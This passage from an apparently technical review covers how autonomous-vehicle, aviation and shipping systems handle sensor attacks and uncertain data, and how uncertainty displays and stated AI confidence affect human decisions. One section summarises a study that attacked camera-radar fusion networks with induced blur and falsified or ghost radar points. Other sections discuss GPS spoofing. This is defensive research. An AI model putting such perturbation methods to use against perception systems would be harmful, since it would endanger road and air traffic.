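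Cautious data fusion keeps the software's confidence from rising too high, but it cannot correct false data shared by several sources. Designers therefore need to record where each source gets its data, count sources with the same origin as one, and keep at least one source that works on a different physical principle from the others.

### Cameras and radar under attack

A trained network may not use cameras and radar as independent checks, even though they work on different principles. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tested five fusion designs on the nuScenes recordings, two that detect objects and three that estimate the distance to every part of the scene. The researchers altered one sensor's data at a time. For cameras, they used three ordinary blurs, four motion blurs that sound waves can cause by shaking an image stabiliser, and the distortion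 from an extra lens. For radar, they falsified distances, added ghost points and removed real ones.

The table shows the change from each design's result on clean data. RC-PDA has two sets of camera results.

| Design | Measure | Weakest vertical blur | Strongest vertical blur | Radar distance error of 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection score (mAP) | −20% | −25% | −4% |
| CRN | Detection score (mAP) | −14% | −25% | −8% |
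| RC-PDA | Average distance error | +37% and +48% | +116% and +175% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave | Average distance error | +251% | +412% | +13% |
| DORN | Average distance error | +104% | +333% | +17% |

Adding a second sensor did not make these designs robust, and camera attacks did far more harm than radar attacks. The detectors commonly propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match. This removes many ghost points, but it also makes it harder for the radar to add objects that the camera missed. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's score by only 3%, which suggests that the radar was contributing little.

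The two kinds of attack are hard to compare because there is no known way to equate an amount of blur with a 200% distance error. The attacks also aimed to lower overall accuracy, not to create or hide a particular object. Blur resembles damage more than convincing false data, so these results may understate what a careful attacker could do. The researchers propose, but have not tested, a defence that measures the gap between the camera's and the radar's distance estimates relative to their reported uncertainties, and changes how much weight each sensor gets when that gap grows.

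### What to tell an operator who cannot be sure

At Schiphol, controllers had to act before anyone could establish the cause. They needed to know which positions were unreliable and what they could use instead. A useful message would begin with the observation, such as "GPS and radar positions have differed by 3 miles since 18:10". It would then list the other displays that use the same GPS data and the sources that don't. "Possible interference, cause unknown" is enough explanation, because naming a suspect would not help controllers land aircraft and might be wrong.

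The message should still mention possible tampering because it affects which backups make sense. If one receiver has broken, the second one on board is probably fine, but jamming or spoofing in the area makes both suspect, along with those on nearby aircraft. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* suggests treating satellite positions in waters with such interference as "advisory rather than authoritative".

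The probability that an alert is correct depends on how common interference is in the area. Suppose a detector flags 99% of flights that suffer interference and 1% of those that don't. Only about 9% of its alerts are correct where one flight in 1,000 is affected, compared with about 97% at the Baltic rate of April 2025. The software should therefore use the local rate to set its confidence in each alert.

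Reports from other crews are the quickest way to update that rate. When several aircraft lose both receivers within minutes, separate equipment faults are unlikely to be the cause. Yet the Dutch controllers did not have all the reports, and the US has a similar gap. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, November 2026) found that the FAA lacks tools to detect interference as it happens and investigates only after someone reports it. GAO attributes a 2022 episode near Dallas to spoofing. The episode confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures, and pilots fell back on radar guidance and ground-based navigation.

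Crews can help by recording what they see even if they are unsure of the cause. JMIC asks them to note the time and place, photograph the affected displays and report as soon as they can.

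## How can uncertainty be shown to the person deciding?

A display has five separate things to convey: the chance of an event, the range of a value, the age and source of the data, which values are estimates, and which sources disagree. An alert such as "GPS and radar positions have differed by 3 miles since 18:10" shows a controller which sources disagree, but not how likely a collision is or how far off the aircraft's position might be. Many systems reduce all five to one confidence score, so the person deciding has to guess what is wrong.

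### Why one score is not enough

A display that gives only the probability of a traffic conflict can make two cases look identical when they call for different actions. Suppose software forecasts that two aircraft will pass 6 nautical miles apart, with a standard deviation of 1 mile, where the required minimum is 5. The chance of a conflict is about 16%. It is also about 16% for another pair with a forecast distance of 10 miles and a standard deviation of 5. A turn that adds 2 miles to the expected distance cuts the chance to about 0.1% for the first pair, but only to 8% for the second, whose forecast is less precise. The controller therefore has good reason to turn an aircraft in the first case and to wait for better data in the second.

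Old data and conflicting data also call for different responses. If a track is doubtful because the last radar echo is a minute old, the next echo may resolve the doubt. If radar and transponder contradict each other, more readings from the same two sources may not help, and the operator needs a third source. A score can also be high for the wrong reason. For example, the GPS speed feed in Ohio gave its top score to repeated old values.

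*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) uses the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of conflicting data. Officers on the warship USS Vincennes reported that an approaching aircraft was descending towards them, while its transponder indicated a commercial flight. The crew took it for an attacking fighter and fired, killing all 290 people on board. A single threat score would have hidden the conflict between the officers' reports and the transponder signal, though nobody can know whether a clearer display would have changed the decision.

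Even a score for one label can mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A camera model may give similar scores to "lorry" and "bus" because fog hides the details (aleatoric) or because the vehicle is unlike anything in its training data (epistemic). A closer look may help in fog, but the operator should distrust the label for an unfamiliar vehicle however clear the picture is. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* that people seem to use different words for the two, such as "chance" or "probability" for randomness and "sure" or "confident" for their own knowledge. A display could also word them differently, with "too foggy to tell a lorry from a bus" or "unfamiliar vehicle type" instead of "confidence 60%".

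### Eight forms

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 70% chance that the queue reaches junction 12 by 8:30 | Gives no idea how early or late it might be |
| Interval | The queue will reach junction 12 between 8:05 and 8:50 (90% range) | Hides which times in the range are likelier |
| Verbal phrase | The queue will probably reach junction 12 by 8:30 | Readers supply their own number |
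| Frequency | On 7 of 10 mornings like this, the queue reached junction 12 by 8:30 | Today may not be like those mornings |
| Quantile dot plot | 20 dots along a time axis, 14 of them before 8:30 | Takes space and some practice |
| Set of possible tracks | Two lines on a chart: the ship stays in its lane or turns to port | Lines look equally likely unless marked |
| Set of possible labels | "Pedestrian or cyclist" | Becomes useless if the set is long |
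| Touch signal | A vibration that moves across the driver's back: vehicle behind, lane unknown | Can carry only a few simple messages |

A set of possible outcomes is the natural choice when an average would be meaningless. If a ship will either hold its course or turn to port, a line drawn midway between the two shows a course it will probably not take. Sets can also contain labels, and "pedestrian or cyclist" is enough for a driver to brake. Conformal prediction can produce such sets with a chosen coverage, as it did for injury levels in the Texas crash study.

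Most of these forms show the chance of an event or the range of a value. None of them automatically shows how old the data is or which values are estimates, so a display needs separate labels for both.

### Ten ways to show when a bus will come

*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) compared ten displays of a bus's arrival time. Each of the 408 online participants saw one display and decided 40 times when to go to the bus stop, earning coins that the researchers converted into a small cash bonus.

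In one scenario, a minute of television at home earned 8 coins, a minute at brunch with friends earned 14, and a minute at the bus stop cost 14. If the bus had not yet come, spending an extra minute at home instead of at the stop was worth 22 coins. Missing the bus meant roughly 30 more minutes at the stop and 30 fewer at brunch, a loss of about 840 coins. Staying another minute was therefore worthwhile only while the chance of the bus coming in that minute was below about 3%. The best decision depended on the small chance of an early bus, which a single predicted time does not show.

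Three of the displays were sentences giving a 60%, 85% or 99% chance that the bus would arrive at a certain time or later. Others showed a range, a smooth probability curve, or a cumulative plot, from which participants could read the chance of still catching the bus at each minute.

Two displays were quantile dot plots. With 20 dots, the software divides the forecast into 20 equally likely slices and puts a dot in each, so each dot stands for a 5% chance. If two dots lie before the eight-minute mark, someone who reaches the stop in eight minutes has a 10% chance of missing the bus. Counting dots is easier than comparing areas under a curve. In earlier research that Fernandes and colleagues summarise, dot plots made people's probability estimates slightly more consistent than other plots did, but the advantage disappeared when too many dots crowded a small screen.

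Participants who saw the 50-dot plot reached 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than those who saw a single predicted time. The cumulative plot and the 20-dot plot did nearly as well. The 99% and 60% sentences came close, but participants who saw the 85% sentence learned little over the 40 decisions and did about as well as those who saw no uncertainty. By the last decision, the 20-dot plot and the 99% sentence gave almost the same average payoff, but decisions based on the sentence were more erratic.

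*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) re-analysed the experiment and made the dot plot look less impressive. Someone who ignored the display and always chose the same sensible minute would have earned 90 to 96% of the best payoff, depending on the scenario. Reading the display perfectly would have added less than 30 cents over all 40 decisions, and only about 5 cents in two of the three scenarios, so participants had little reason to make an effort.

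The ranking changed too. The original comparison used the last decision and combined the scenarios. When the re-analysis used all 40 decisions and kept the scenarios separate, the 60% sentence ranked first in two scenarios and the 85% sentence in the third. The 50-dot plot came fourth, fourth and eighth. This ranking is not final either, because the re-analysis used a different statistical model and could not exactly reproduce the original payoffs. But because a sentence ranked near the bottom in one analysis and first in part of the other, no form should be declared the best. Several probably work about equally well for this task.

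The re-analysis also covered an experiment in which people judged from two forecasts whether a new player would improve a fantasy sports team. People's estimates reflected the most information when they saw dot plots and the least when they saw an animation that showed one possible outcome after another. Viewers may have stopped watching before seeing enough outcomes. A controller who glances at a screen for a second would probably get even less from an animation.

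### Signals for drivers whose eyes are busy

A driver has to watch the road, so even a good visual display may go unread. Designers of earlier car displays tried a confused face, a row of seven bars like a phone's signal strength, and a heartbeat that speeds up from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the automation becomes less reliable. The driver has to look at the display to read any of these, and they show that something is wrong but not where.

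Krüger, Driessen and colleagues (2020), in *Feeling Uncertain*, tested a vibrating belt with 14 drivers in a simulator. The position of the vibration showed the direction of an approaching vehicle. The vibration started when a collision was nine seconds away and grew stronger as the time shrank. When the car's sensors could not tell which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration moved back and forth across the possible directions. The belt conveyed uncertainty through this less specific direction, with no separate warning that the sensors were unreliable.

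The researchers measured how close in time drivers came to hitting another vehicle. In fog, this shortest time to contact averaged 3.92 seconds with precise signals, 2.59 seconds with vague ones, and 1.24 seconds when the belt left out vehicles more than 33 metres away, which it could not place in a lane. Drivers also reported a lower workload with the vague signals than without them.

This is good evidence that a vague early warning can be better than none, although the group was small. It does not show that marking the vagueness helped, because no driver received an uncertain direction presented as precise. The belt also had an advantage that control-room displays usually lack, because its wearer needed only a rough direction to look the right way.

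### What air traffic controllers want to see

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, tried adding uncertainty ranges to two tools for controllers, a display of vertical flight paths and a tool that predicts traffic conflicts. *The display of uncertainty information on the working position* (Schaefer, Gizdavu and Nicholls, 2004) describes the resulting "uncertainty bubbles", which show the range of a prediction as well as its mean. Suppose a climbing aircraft is predicted to be at 30,000 feet when it crosses another's path, but could be anywhere from 28,000 to 31,500 feet. A bubble covering that range would show the controller that an aircraft crossing at 31,000 feet is not safely clear. Schaefer and colleagues ran experiments on the tools' usability and their effect on controllers' workload.

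A controller with many aircraft to watch may not want to interpret a bubble for each. In *Evaluation of Advanced Conflict Modelling in the Highly Interactive Problem Solver*, van Doorn, Bakker and Meckiff (2001) write that controllers generally "wish simply to know whether or not there will be a conflict". This is the judgement of researchers who worked with controllers, not the result of a survey, but it is plausible because a controller must either move an aircraft or leave it alone.

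One tool for air traffic controllers turned collision probabilities into no-go zones. The controller selected an aircraft, and the software tested a series of alternative routes for it against the other traffic. It then outlined the parts of those routes where the risk of collision was above a threshold, so the controller could see where not to send the aircraft without reading any probabilities.

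Van Doorn and colleagues tried the zones with one controller, using thresholds of 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million. For two aircraft on crossing paths, the one-in-a-million zone almost exactly matched the zone given by the usual 5-nautical-mile rule. The controller was most comfortable with this one, possibly because it fitted his mental picture of the rule. For two aircraft approaching head-on, he was not satisfied with any of the zones and wanted one that stretched further along the route, to prompt an early turn. One person's opinion cannot settle what controllers prefer, but his objection shows that the shape on the screen has to suit the manoeuvre, and a better probability model would not solve that problem.

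### Arrival times at Schiphol

Planners who set the landing order at a busy airport have more time than controllers, so they might benefit more from seeing the spread. In Europe they typically fix the order 30 to 40 minutes before landing. Fixing it earlier could save fuel by letting aircraft make small speed changes over a long distance, but the predictions are not good enough for that. A runway handles 40 to 50 landings an hour, or little more than a minute for each. When an aircraft is 20 minutes away, its own computer can predict its arrival with a standard deviation of about 30 seconds. For an aircraft still on the ground at its departure airport, the standard deviation can be 15 minutes.

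Tielrooij (2022), in *Arrival Management Support in the Presence of Prediction Uncertainty*, designed a display that shows planners the uncertainty in predicted landing times. Planners already use a timeline with a mark at each aircraft's predicted landing time. Tielrooij added a curve of possible times for each aircraft. Above these curves, a filled area showed how many aircraft were expected to need the runway at each moment, with a line marking the runway's capacity.

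In the first experiment, 16 staff, students and former students had to space simulated aircraft at least 200 seconds apart. None of the display versions clearly improved their planning. In one version, showing the uncertainty reduced unnecessary changes to arrival times but left more aircraft too close together. In another, which also indicated how much delay was needed, showing the uncertainty had no clear effect on either. Workload rose with both versions.

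The design may explain part of this. Suppose two aircraft are due at the same moment and each needs the runway for 200 seconds. If their times are certain, the filled area rises to 2, twice the runway's capacity, and the overlap is easy to see. If each time has a standard deviation of 200 seconds, each aircraft has only a 38% chance of needing the runway at the busiest moment, so the area rises to just 0.77, below the capacity line. Yet there is still a 52% chance that the two aircraft will arrive less than 200 seconds apart. Several participants found overlaps harder to recognise when the display showed uncertainty.

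Tielrooij then ran a smaller experiment with eight of the same people, lighter traffic, more advice on strategy and software that corrected small spacing errors in the last hour. Again there was no clear benefit. In the busier scenario, participants made their changes later when they could see the uncertainty, but the schedules did not clearly improve. The display was meant to make early decisions possible, although waiting can be a sensible response to a vague forecast. A third experiment, with a version of the display for several runways, also showed no advantage.

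These results count against this particular display more than against showing the spread in general. The participants were not controllers, and in the first experiment the simulation ran at 30 times normal speed. But when Tielrooij combined the display with prediction errors recorded in 2014, the curves were so wide that the display offered little useful information more than 30 minutes ahead.

### A plain answer or the spread?

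A plain yes or no suits a decision that must be made quickly and has one obvious response. It takes up almost no space, and everyone reads it the same way. However, it hides the threshold. In van Doorn and colleagues' tests, the same two aircraft produced a small or large zone depending on how much risk the designer would accept. Near the threshold, a tiny change in the data can turn a "no" into a "yes", and a user who sees only the answer may conclude that the software is unreliable.

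Showing the spread of a forecast is more useful when mistakes have different consequences for different users, or when users can choose when to act. A bus passenger with an exam to sit should leave earlier than one going shopping, even though the forecast is the same for both. A dot plot or a well-chosen range lets each passenger decide when to leave, whereas a single recommended time can't suit both.

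For professional planners, the best solution may be a simple answer calculated from the spread of the predictions. Tielrooij proposes showing the "stable sequence horizon", the period within which aircraft are unlikely to swap places in the landing order. Suppose two aircraft are due three minutes apart. If each predicted arrival time has a standard deviation of one minute, the chance that they arrive in the opposite order is about 2%. If the standard deviation is five minutes, the chance is 34%. A line on the display could mark how far ahead the order is firm enough to act on, and it would move as the predictions got better or worse. Planners could read this more directly from the line than from the two probability curves, but Tielrooij did not test the idea with users.

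### Common misreadings

People interpret words such as "likely" differently, and the same person may interpret them differently in another context. If a display warns of a "possible traffic conflict", one controller may take this to mean a 10% chance and another a 50% chance. Putting the number next to the phrase removes most of the ambiguity. But replacing words with pictures may not make people more consistent. Dreslin and Baweja describe a 2025 experiment in which intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to verbal expressions of probability than to visual ones, and were inconsistent with both.

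People can mistake the two ends of a range for separate predictions. Fernandes and colleagues give the example of a forecast range for the day's highest temperature, whose lower end people take for the night's low. Similarly, a driver who sees "20–35 minutes" might think 20 is the time without traffic and 35 the time in rush hour. "If you leave now, the trip could take 20 to 35 minutes" is longer but harder to misread.

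People may also mistake a boundary for a hard limit. If a chart shows the region that contains a ship's position with 95% probability, the ship will be outside it one time in 20, often only just outside, so a crew that steers along the edge has not avoided the danger. Researchers who study statistical charts use a related term, the cliff effect, for a sudden change in readers' confidence when a result crosses a conventional boundary. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) examines whether chart design can reduce this effect. On a traffic display, a faded edge or two nested outlines, such as 50% and 95%, would at least show that the risk does not stop at a line.

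Blank areas are perhaps the most dangerous, because they give no sign that data may be missing. An empty stretch of taxiway on a screen can mean that no vehicle is there or, as at LaGuardia, that the system has failed to form a track. The belt in the driving simulator was similarly ambiguous when it left out uncertain signals, because it gave no signal both when the lane was clear and when the sensors could not place a car. Drivers were then less aware that the sensors had a problem. Shading the areas without reliable coverage would show where a blank could mean missing data.

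### Room on the screen

Every extra mark on a display takes attention from the others. In Tielrooij's first experiment, four participants said that in heavy traffic they spaced the aircraft symbols evenly and ignored the more elaborate information. Extra labels can also mislead. In trials for the bus study, some participants mistook a note that a bus was "late" for a sign of how uncertain its arrival was. The forecast already took lateness into account, so Fernandes and colleagues removed the note.

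A practical compromise is to mark only the exceptions. Tracks based on fresh, consistent measurements keep their normal symbol, and the symbol changes if the position is old, estimated or disputed. The operator can select a track to see the details. People may then trust every unmarked track, so the software should use the normal symbol only after it has checked the data. If the check itself fails, the display has to show that too.

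Here is how this might look for one ship on another ship's display. The ship and the numbers are invented, and distances are in nautical miles. The original line reads:

> ANNA, cargo, 12 knots. Passes 0.9 miles ahead. Confidence 82%.

A better version would be:

> ANNA, cargo, 12 knots. SOURCES DISAGREE BY 1.4 MILES.
>
> Radar: passes 0.1–0.5 miles ahead. Last echo 90 seconds ago; position estimated since then.
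>
> Transponder: passes 1.3–1.7 miles ahead. Received 10 seconds ago.
>
> Chance of passing within 0.5 miles: 98% if the radar is right, under 1% if the transponder is right.

The original line gave 0.9 miles, the average of 0.3 and 1.5, which neither source supports. The new version also lets the crew rule out the age of the radar data as the explanation for the 1.4-mile gap. At 12 knots, a ship covers 0.3 miles in 90 seconds, so even if the Anna had turned round immediately after the last echo, it would be only about 0.6 miles from the estimated position.

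The line gives no overall probability because that would depend on how likely each source is to be wrong, which the software may be unable to estimate reliably. On a crowded screen, the words "sources disagree" and the two passing distances would be enough, with the rest available on request. A crew with several minutes to spare can check the Anna's position by eye or wait for a new echo, but otherwise it should assume the closer pass.

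## Do people decide better when they are told how sure the system is?

Telling people how sure the software is improves their decisions in some tasks, but usually by much less than giving them the software's answer does. It can also do harm, because people seldom notice when a stated confidence is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from members of the public doing online tasks for small payments. The experiments with air traffic controllers are few and small, and they mainly tested imperfect tools rather than displays of uncertainty.

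### Agreement is a poor measure of judgement

Appropriate reliance means following a system when its answer is more likely to be right than your own, and overriding it when it isn't. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated answer replace your own search for evidence. It can lead someone to act on wrong information, as happened on the Royal Majesty, or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded.

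A control centre can easily record how often its staff accept the software's advice, but that figure is a poor measure of how well they decide. Suppose three controllers each decide the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and the software is right in 80 of them.

| | Controller A | Controller B | Controller C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the software is right (80 cases) | 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Agrees when the software is wrong (20 cases) | 20 | 4 | 16 |
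| Total agreement | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 92 | 68 |

B and C agree with the software equally often, but B makes 24 more correct decisions. A agrees most and can never do better than the software alone. A useful test therefore measures agreement separately for right and wrong advice. A single bad outcome still doesn't prove bad judgement. If well-calibrated software gives advice with 95% confidence and the controller has no other evidence, following it is sensible, even though the advice will be wrong one time in 20.

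In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people ten picture puzzles each, along with an AI's answers, six of which were right. People who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer accepted 75.8% of its correct answers and corrected 37.5% of its mistakes. Those who saw an explanation written by a language model accepted more of the correct answers (84.2%) but corrected only 16.2% of the mistakes. With 20 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. Total scores were similar, at 60.5% and about 57%, so they don't show how differently the two groups handled correct and incorrect answers.

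### Experiments with and without a stated uncertainty

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) ran one of the larger tests in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*. Their 445 online participants read short descriptions of people and judged, for example, whether a student would pass a course or a borrower was a good credit risk. Some had no help, some saw a model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Each person made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. Seeing the prediction raised accuracy a great deal. Adding the uncertainty picture raised it slightly more, but this further gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). In a second experiment with 600 people, the researchers compared four ways of drawing the uncertainty and found no meaningful difference.

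Marusich and colleagues checked the uncertainty estimates against the true answers before showing them to anyone. This made the test more favourable to the estimates than real use would be, since no operational system can do such a check for a live case. But the participants knew nothing that the model didn't, which made it harder for the estimates to improve their decisions. If a model is well calibrated and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person with nothing to add should accept every answer that is more than 50% likely, whether the figure is 60% or 90%. Of the 150 people who saw the prediction alone, 2 scored higher than the model, compared with 7 of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty.

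A 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy fits this explanation. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that confidence scores in that experiment brought people's trust closer to the model's real performance but did not by themselves improve the joint decisions of person and model. The outcome also depended on whether people knew enough themselves to make up for the model's errors.

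Cohen and colleagues found no clear gain from probabilities either. In the picture puzzles, people scored 24.6% without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the four kinds of AI support. Seeing probabilities was not significantly better than seeing the answer alone. In another study, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test, scoring 47.0% with probabilities, 48.5% with the answer alone and 72.5% with a language model's written explanation. Explanations may have helped on the logic questions and not in the puzzles because a reader can check a verbal argument step by step.

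The probabilities in the puzzles did contain useful information. Cohen and colleagues tried a simple rule on the same participants' responses: accept the AI's answer if its top probability is much higher than the next one, and otherwise keep the person's answer. This rule would have scored 69.5%, nine points more than the participants scored when they saw the same probabilities. The researchers devised it after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

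The benefit of giving probabilities is clearer when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. If salting a road costs £1,000 and leaving it unsalted on an icy night costs £5,000, salting saves money on average whenever the chance of ice is above 20%. A forecast of "no ice" for any chance below 50% would therefore lead to the wrong decision whenever the chance is between 20% and 50%. Joslyn and LeClerc tested this kind of decision by asking participants to play a road-maintenance manager who could pay for salt. Participants decided better when the temperature forecast included its uncertainty. Marusich and colleagues cite this work among several weather studies that favour probabilities over a plain yes or no.

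Showing a system's uncertainty can also help people know when to pay attention. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested their heartbeat display for automated cars with 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway through changing fog while the driver searched for targets on a tablet. It prompted the driver to take over once, seven seconds before a collision. Drivers with the display adjusted their trust better to the conditions, were more aware of the situation before taking over and took over more safely. But they also had a significantly higher workload and did worse at the tablet task.

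The benefit came with a drawback, and its cause is less certain. The screen also turned red for half a second whenever the heart rate rose, so some of the improvement may have come from the flash catching the driver's eye. A 2013 study by Helldin and others, which Kunze and colleagues cite, had a more attractive result. Drivers who saw the car's confidence as a row of bars spent longer looking away from the road than the other drivers did, yet took over faster when needed. Drivers who rely on a system appropriately should behave this way, watching less when it is working well and more when it isn't.

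### When the stated confidence is wrong

Suppose a controller is right 65% of the time on a certain type of case. Advice that is right 60% of the time isn't worth following, but if overconfident software labels it 70%, the controller will probably follow it. Underconfident software leads the controller to reject advice that is worth following.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 online participants whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group. Only its average stated confidence differed, making it overconfident for some participants and unconfident for others. People without AI help were right on 65.1% of the photographs.

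| Average stated confidence | AI advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 |

An error of ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit. If the calibrated group started near the usual 65%, it finished at about 77%, better than either people or the AI alone. Only 26% of the overconfident group and 29% of the underconfident group identified the error, and most of the others thought the confidence was about right.

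Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new people, telling each group whether its AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated and giving feedback during ten practice tasks. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their decisions hardly improved. People with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy gain was 8.0 points, not significantly different from 7.2. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were as good as before.

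The wording of the warning may have contributed to this. Its example was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points when the real one was ten. A more exact warning might have worked better. Still, anyone who knows that the software overstates its confidence by ten points can correct the number before operators see it, which is safer than asking each operator to correct it.

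Nizri and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that calibration made no difference to what people did. In their experiments, 150 people read rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and 175 people acted as loan officers. Calibrating the rain model cut the average gap between stated and actual probability from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8. Neither people's trust nor the correlation between the model's forecasts and people's actions changed noticeably.

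The two results are compatible, because a correlation can't detect the kind of error that Li and colleagues created. If a model adds ten points to every forecast, the correlation between forecasts and actions can stay the same while people cancel too many picnics. A high correlation shows only that people follow the model, which they may do even when it is wrong.

Nizri and colleagues did raise the correlation by deliberately changing the calibrated numbers. They used prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh risks, in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the values used here, people would treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%, so the software displayed more extreme numbers to compensate. That may suit a consumer app, but it is a poor idea for a control room, where staff compare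 numbers from several systems and check them against records. A 90% displayed in place of a calibrated 79% would not match those records.

### Learning from outcomes

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 online participants to judge 50 times whether an AI had correctly said which colour of moving dots was more numerous. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned immediately after each judgement whether they were correct.

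| Confidence signal | Correct in trials 1–10 | Correct in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

In the reversed condition, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. People seem able to mentally shift or stretch a confidence scale fairly quickly, but many don't consider that it might be reversed.

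Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a short formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they react to differences in its confidence. After each outcome, both change in proportion to the gap between v and what happened. In the overconfident condition, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while average w rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. Someone with those average values would at first treat a stated 60% as about 70% and a stated 80% as about 80%, but after 50 trials would treat them as about 32% and 88%. They would have learned to discount moderate confidence heavily while still accepting high confidence, which is more useful than distrusting everything.

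The task made learning unusually easy. Someone who used the confidence score perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, far more often than a typical score allows. Li and Steyvers also caution that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or not at all.

In traffic control, operators often cannot tell whether a warning was correct because they act to prevent what it predicted. When software warns of a conflict between two aircraft, the controller turns one of them and they pass safely. They would also have passed safely if the warning had been false, so the controller learns nothing about its accuracy. A road operator who opens a diversion before a predicted queue forms has the same problem. Serious warnings are also rare. If the software gives ten warnings a year with 90% confidence, one should be false. If its true accuracy is 80%, two should be false, and nobody could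 reliably notice that difference from experience.

### Controllers with imperfect tools

Relying on a tool can make professional controllers perform worse in some cases, even if it helps them on average. In experiments published in 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman found that a tool for detecting traffic conflicts improved experienced controllers' performance when it was reliable, but that they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it when it was imperfect. Kunze and colleagues cite this work as evidence that complacency affects where people look, and therefore whether they notice a failure.

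The FAA set out to measure how reliable such a tool must be. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) planned to vary the tool's reliability over five levels, from about 60% to 86% correct. Eight working controllers each completed 12 simulated sessions. But a fault in the set-up left the relevant settings at their default values throughout, so the main question went unanswered, and most of the analysis used only six of the 12 sessions.

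Controllers took less than half as long to correct a poor altitude instruction when the alerts appeared on the main radar screen. They accepted the tool even though it was less reliable than the system then in use. But observers rated their awareness of the traffic slightly lower, because the reliance on alerts that sped up corrections also meant that controllers tended to wait for alerts instead of looking for conflicts themselves.

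The alerts also expressed uncertainty in a simple way. Red meant that the predicted paths themselves came too close, and yellow meant that they might do so once the software allowed for error around each path. Controllers complained of nuisance alerts when the older algorithm showed both colours on the main screen. They reported less distraction with an improved algorithm that showed only red there, but because the algorithm and the display changed together, either could explain the improvement.

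However, controllers wanted to keep some of the weaker warnings. One wondered aloud why two aircraft on course to pass about 6 nautical miles apart were not shown in red. A yellow alert for them was on a second screen, which the controller wasn't using. The required minimum separation was 5 miles. Afterwards, several controllers asked for some warning of near misses above that minimum, but their preferred limits ranged from 5.5 to 8 miles.

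Willems and colleagues' method of checking alerts could help with the feedback problem. For each alert, they reran the simulation with only the instructions given up to that moment and measured how close the two aircraft would have come if nobody had intervened. A training department could do the same with recorded traffic and show controllers which alerts had been real. This feedback would depend on a simulation, but it would be better than no feedback.

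*The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Air Traffic Controller Performance*, a NASA study by Mercer, Bienert and colleagues, tested whether four retired controllers could keep simulated arrivals towards Atlanta on schedule when the software's forecasts were wrong. The wind forecasts had typical errors of up to 30 knots in the main runs, and the software also relied on wrong assumptions about how aircraft climb and descend. The controllers still delivered 578 of 598 aircraft (97%) within 25 seconds of the scheduled time. Larger errors made no significant difference to punctuality, distance flown or reported workload.

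Controllers also did better with imperfect forecasts than with very little help. In two later runs with only basic tools, 87% of aircraft were on time. Adding one function that updated the forecast as soon as a controller entered a new speed brought this back to at least 94%.

Safety may have suffered even though punctuality did not. Over the whole study, aircraft came too close to each other five times, always in runs that combined large wind errors with large errors in aircraft performance. Mercer and colleagues suggest that correcting for the errors may have distracted the controllers from neighbouring aircraft. Five events are too few to be sure of this, and all of them happened in the more difficult traffic scenarios. Two runs with even larger wind errors had no such events.

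The errors also stayed the same throughout each 55-minute run, so the controllers could learn them. If every aircraft arrives later than predicted, a controller soon allows for it, as the participants in the dot experiment learned to correct a constant bias. Mercer and colleagues concluded that automation need not be perfect, "just predictable". An error that changes every few minutes, as might happen when a sensor keeps dropping out, would be much harder to learn.

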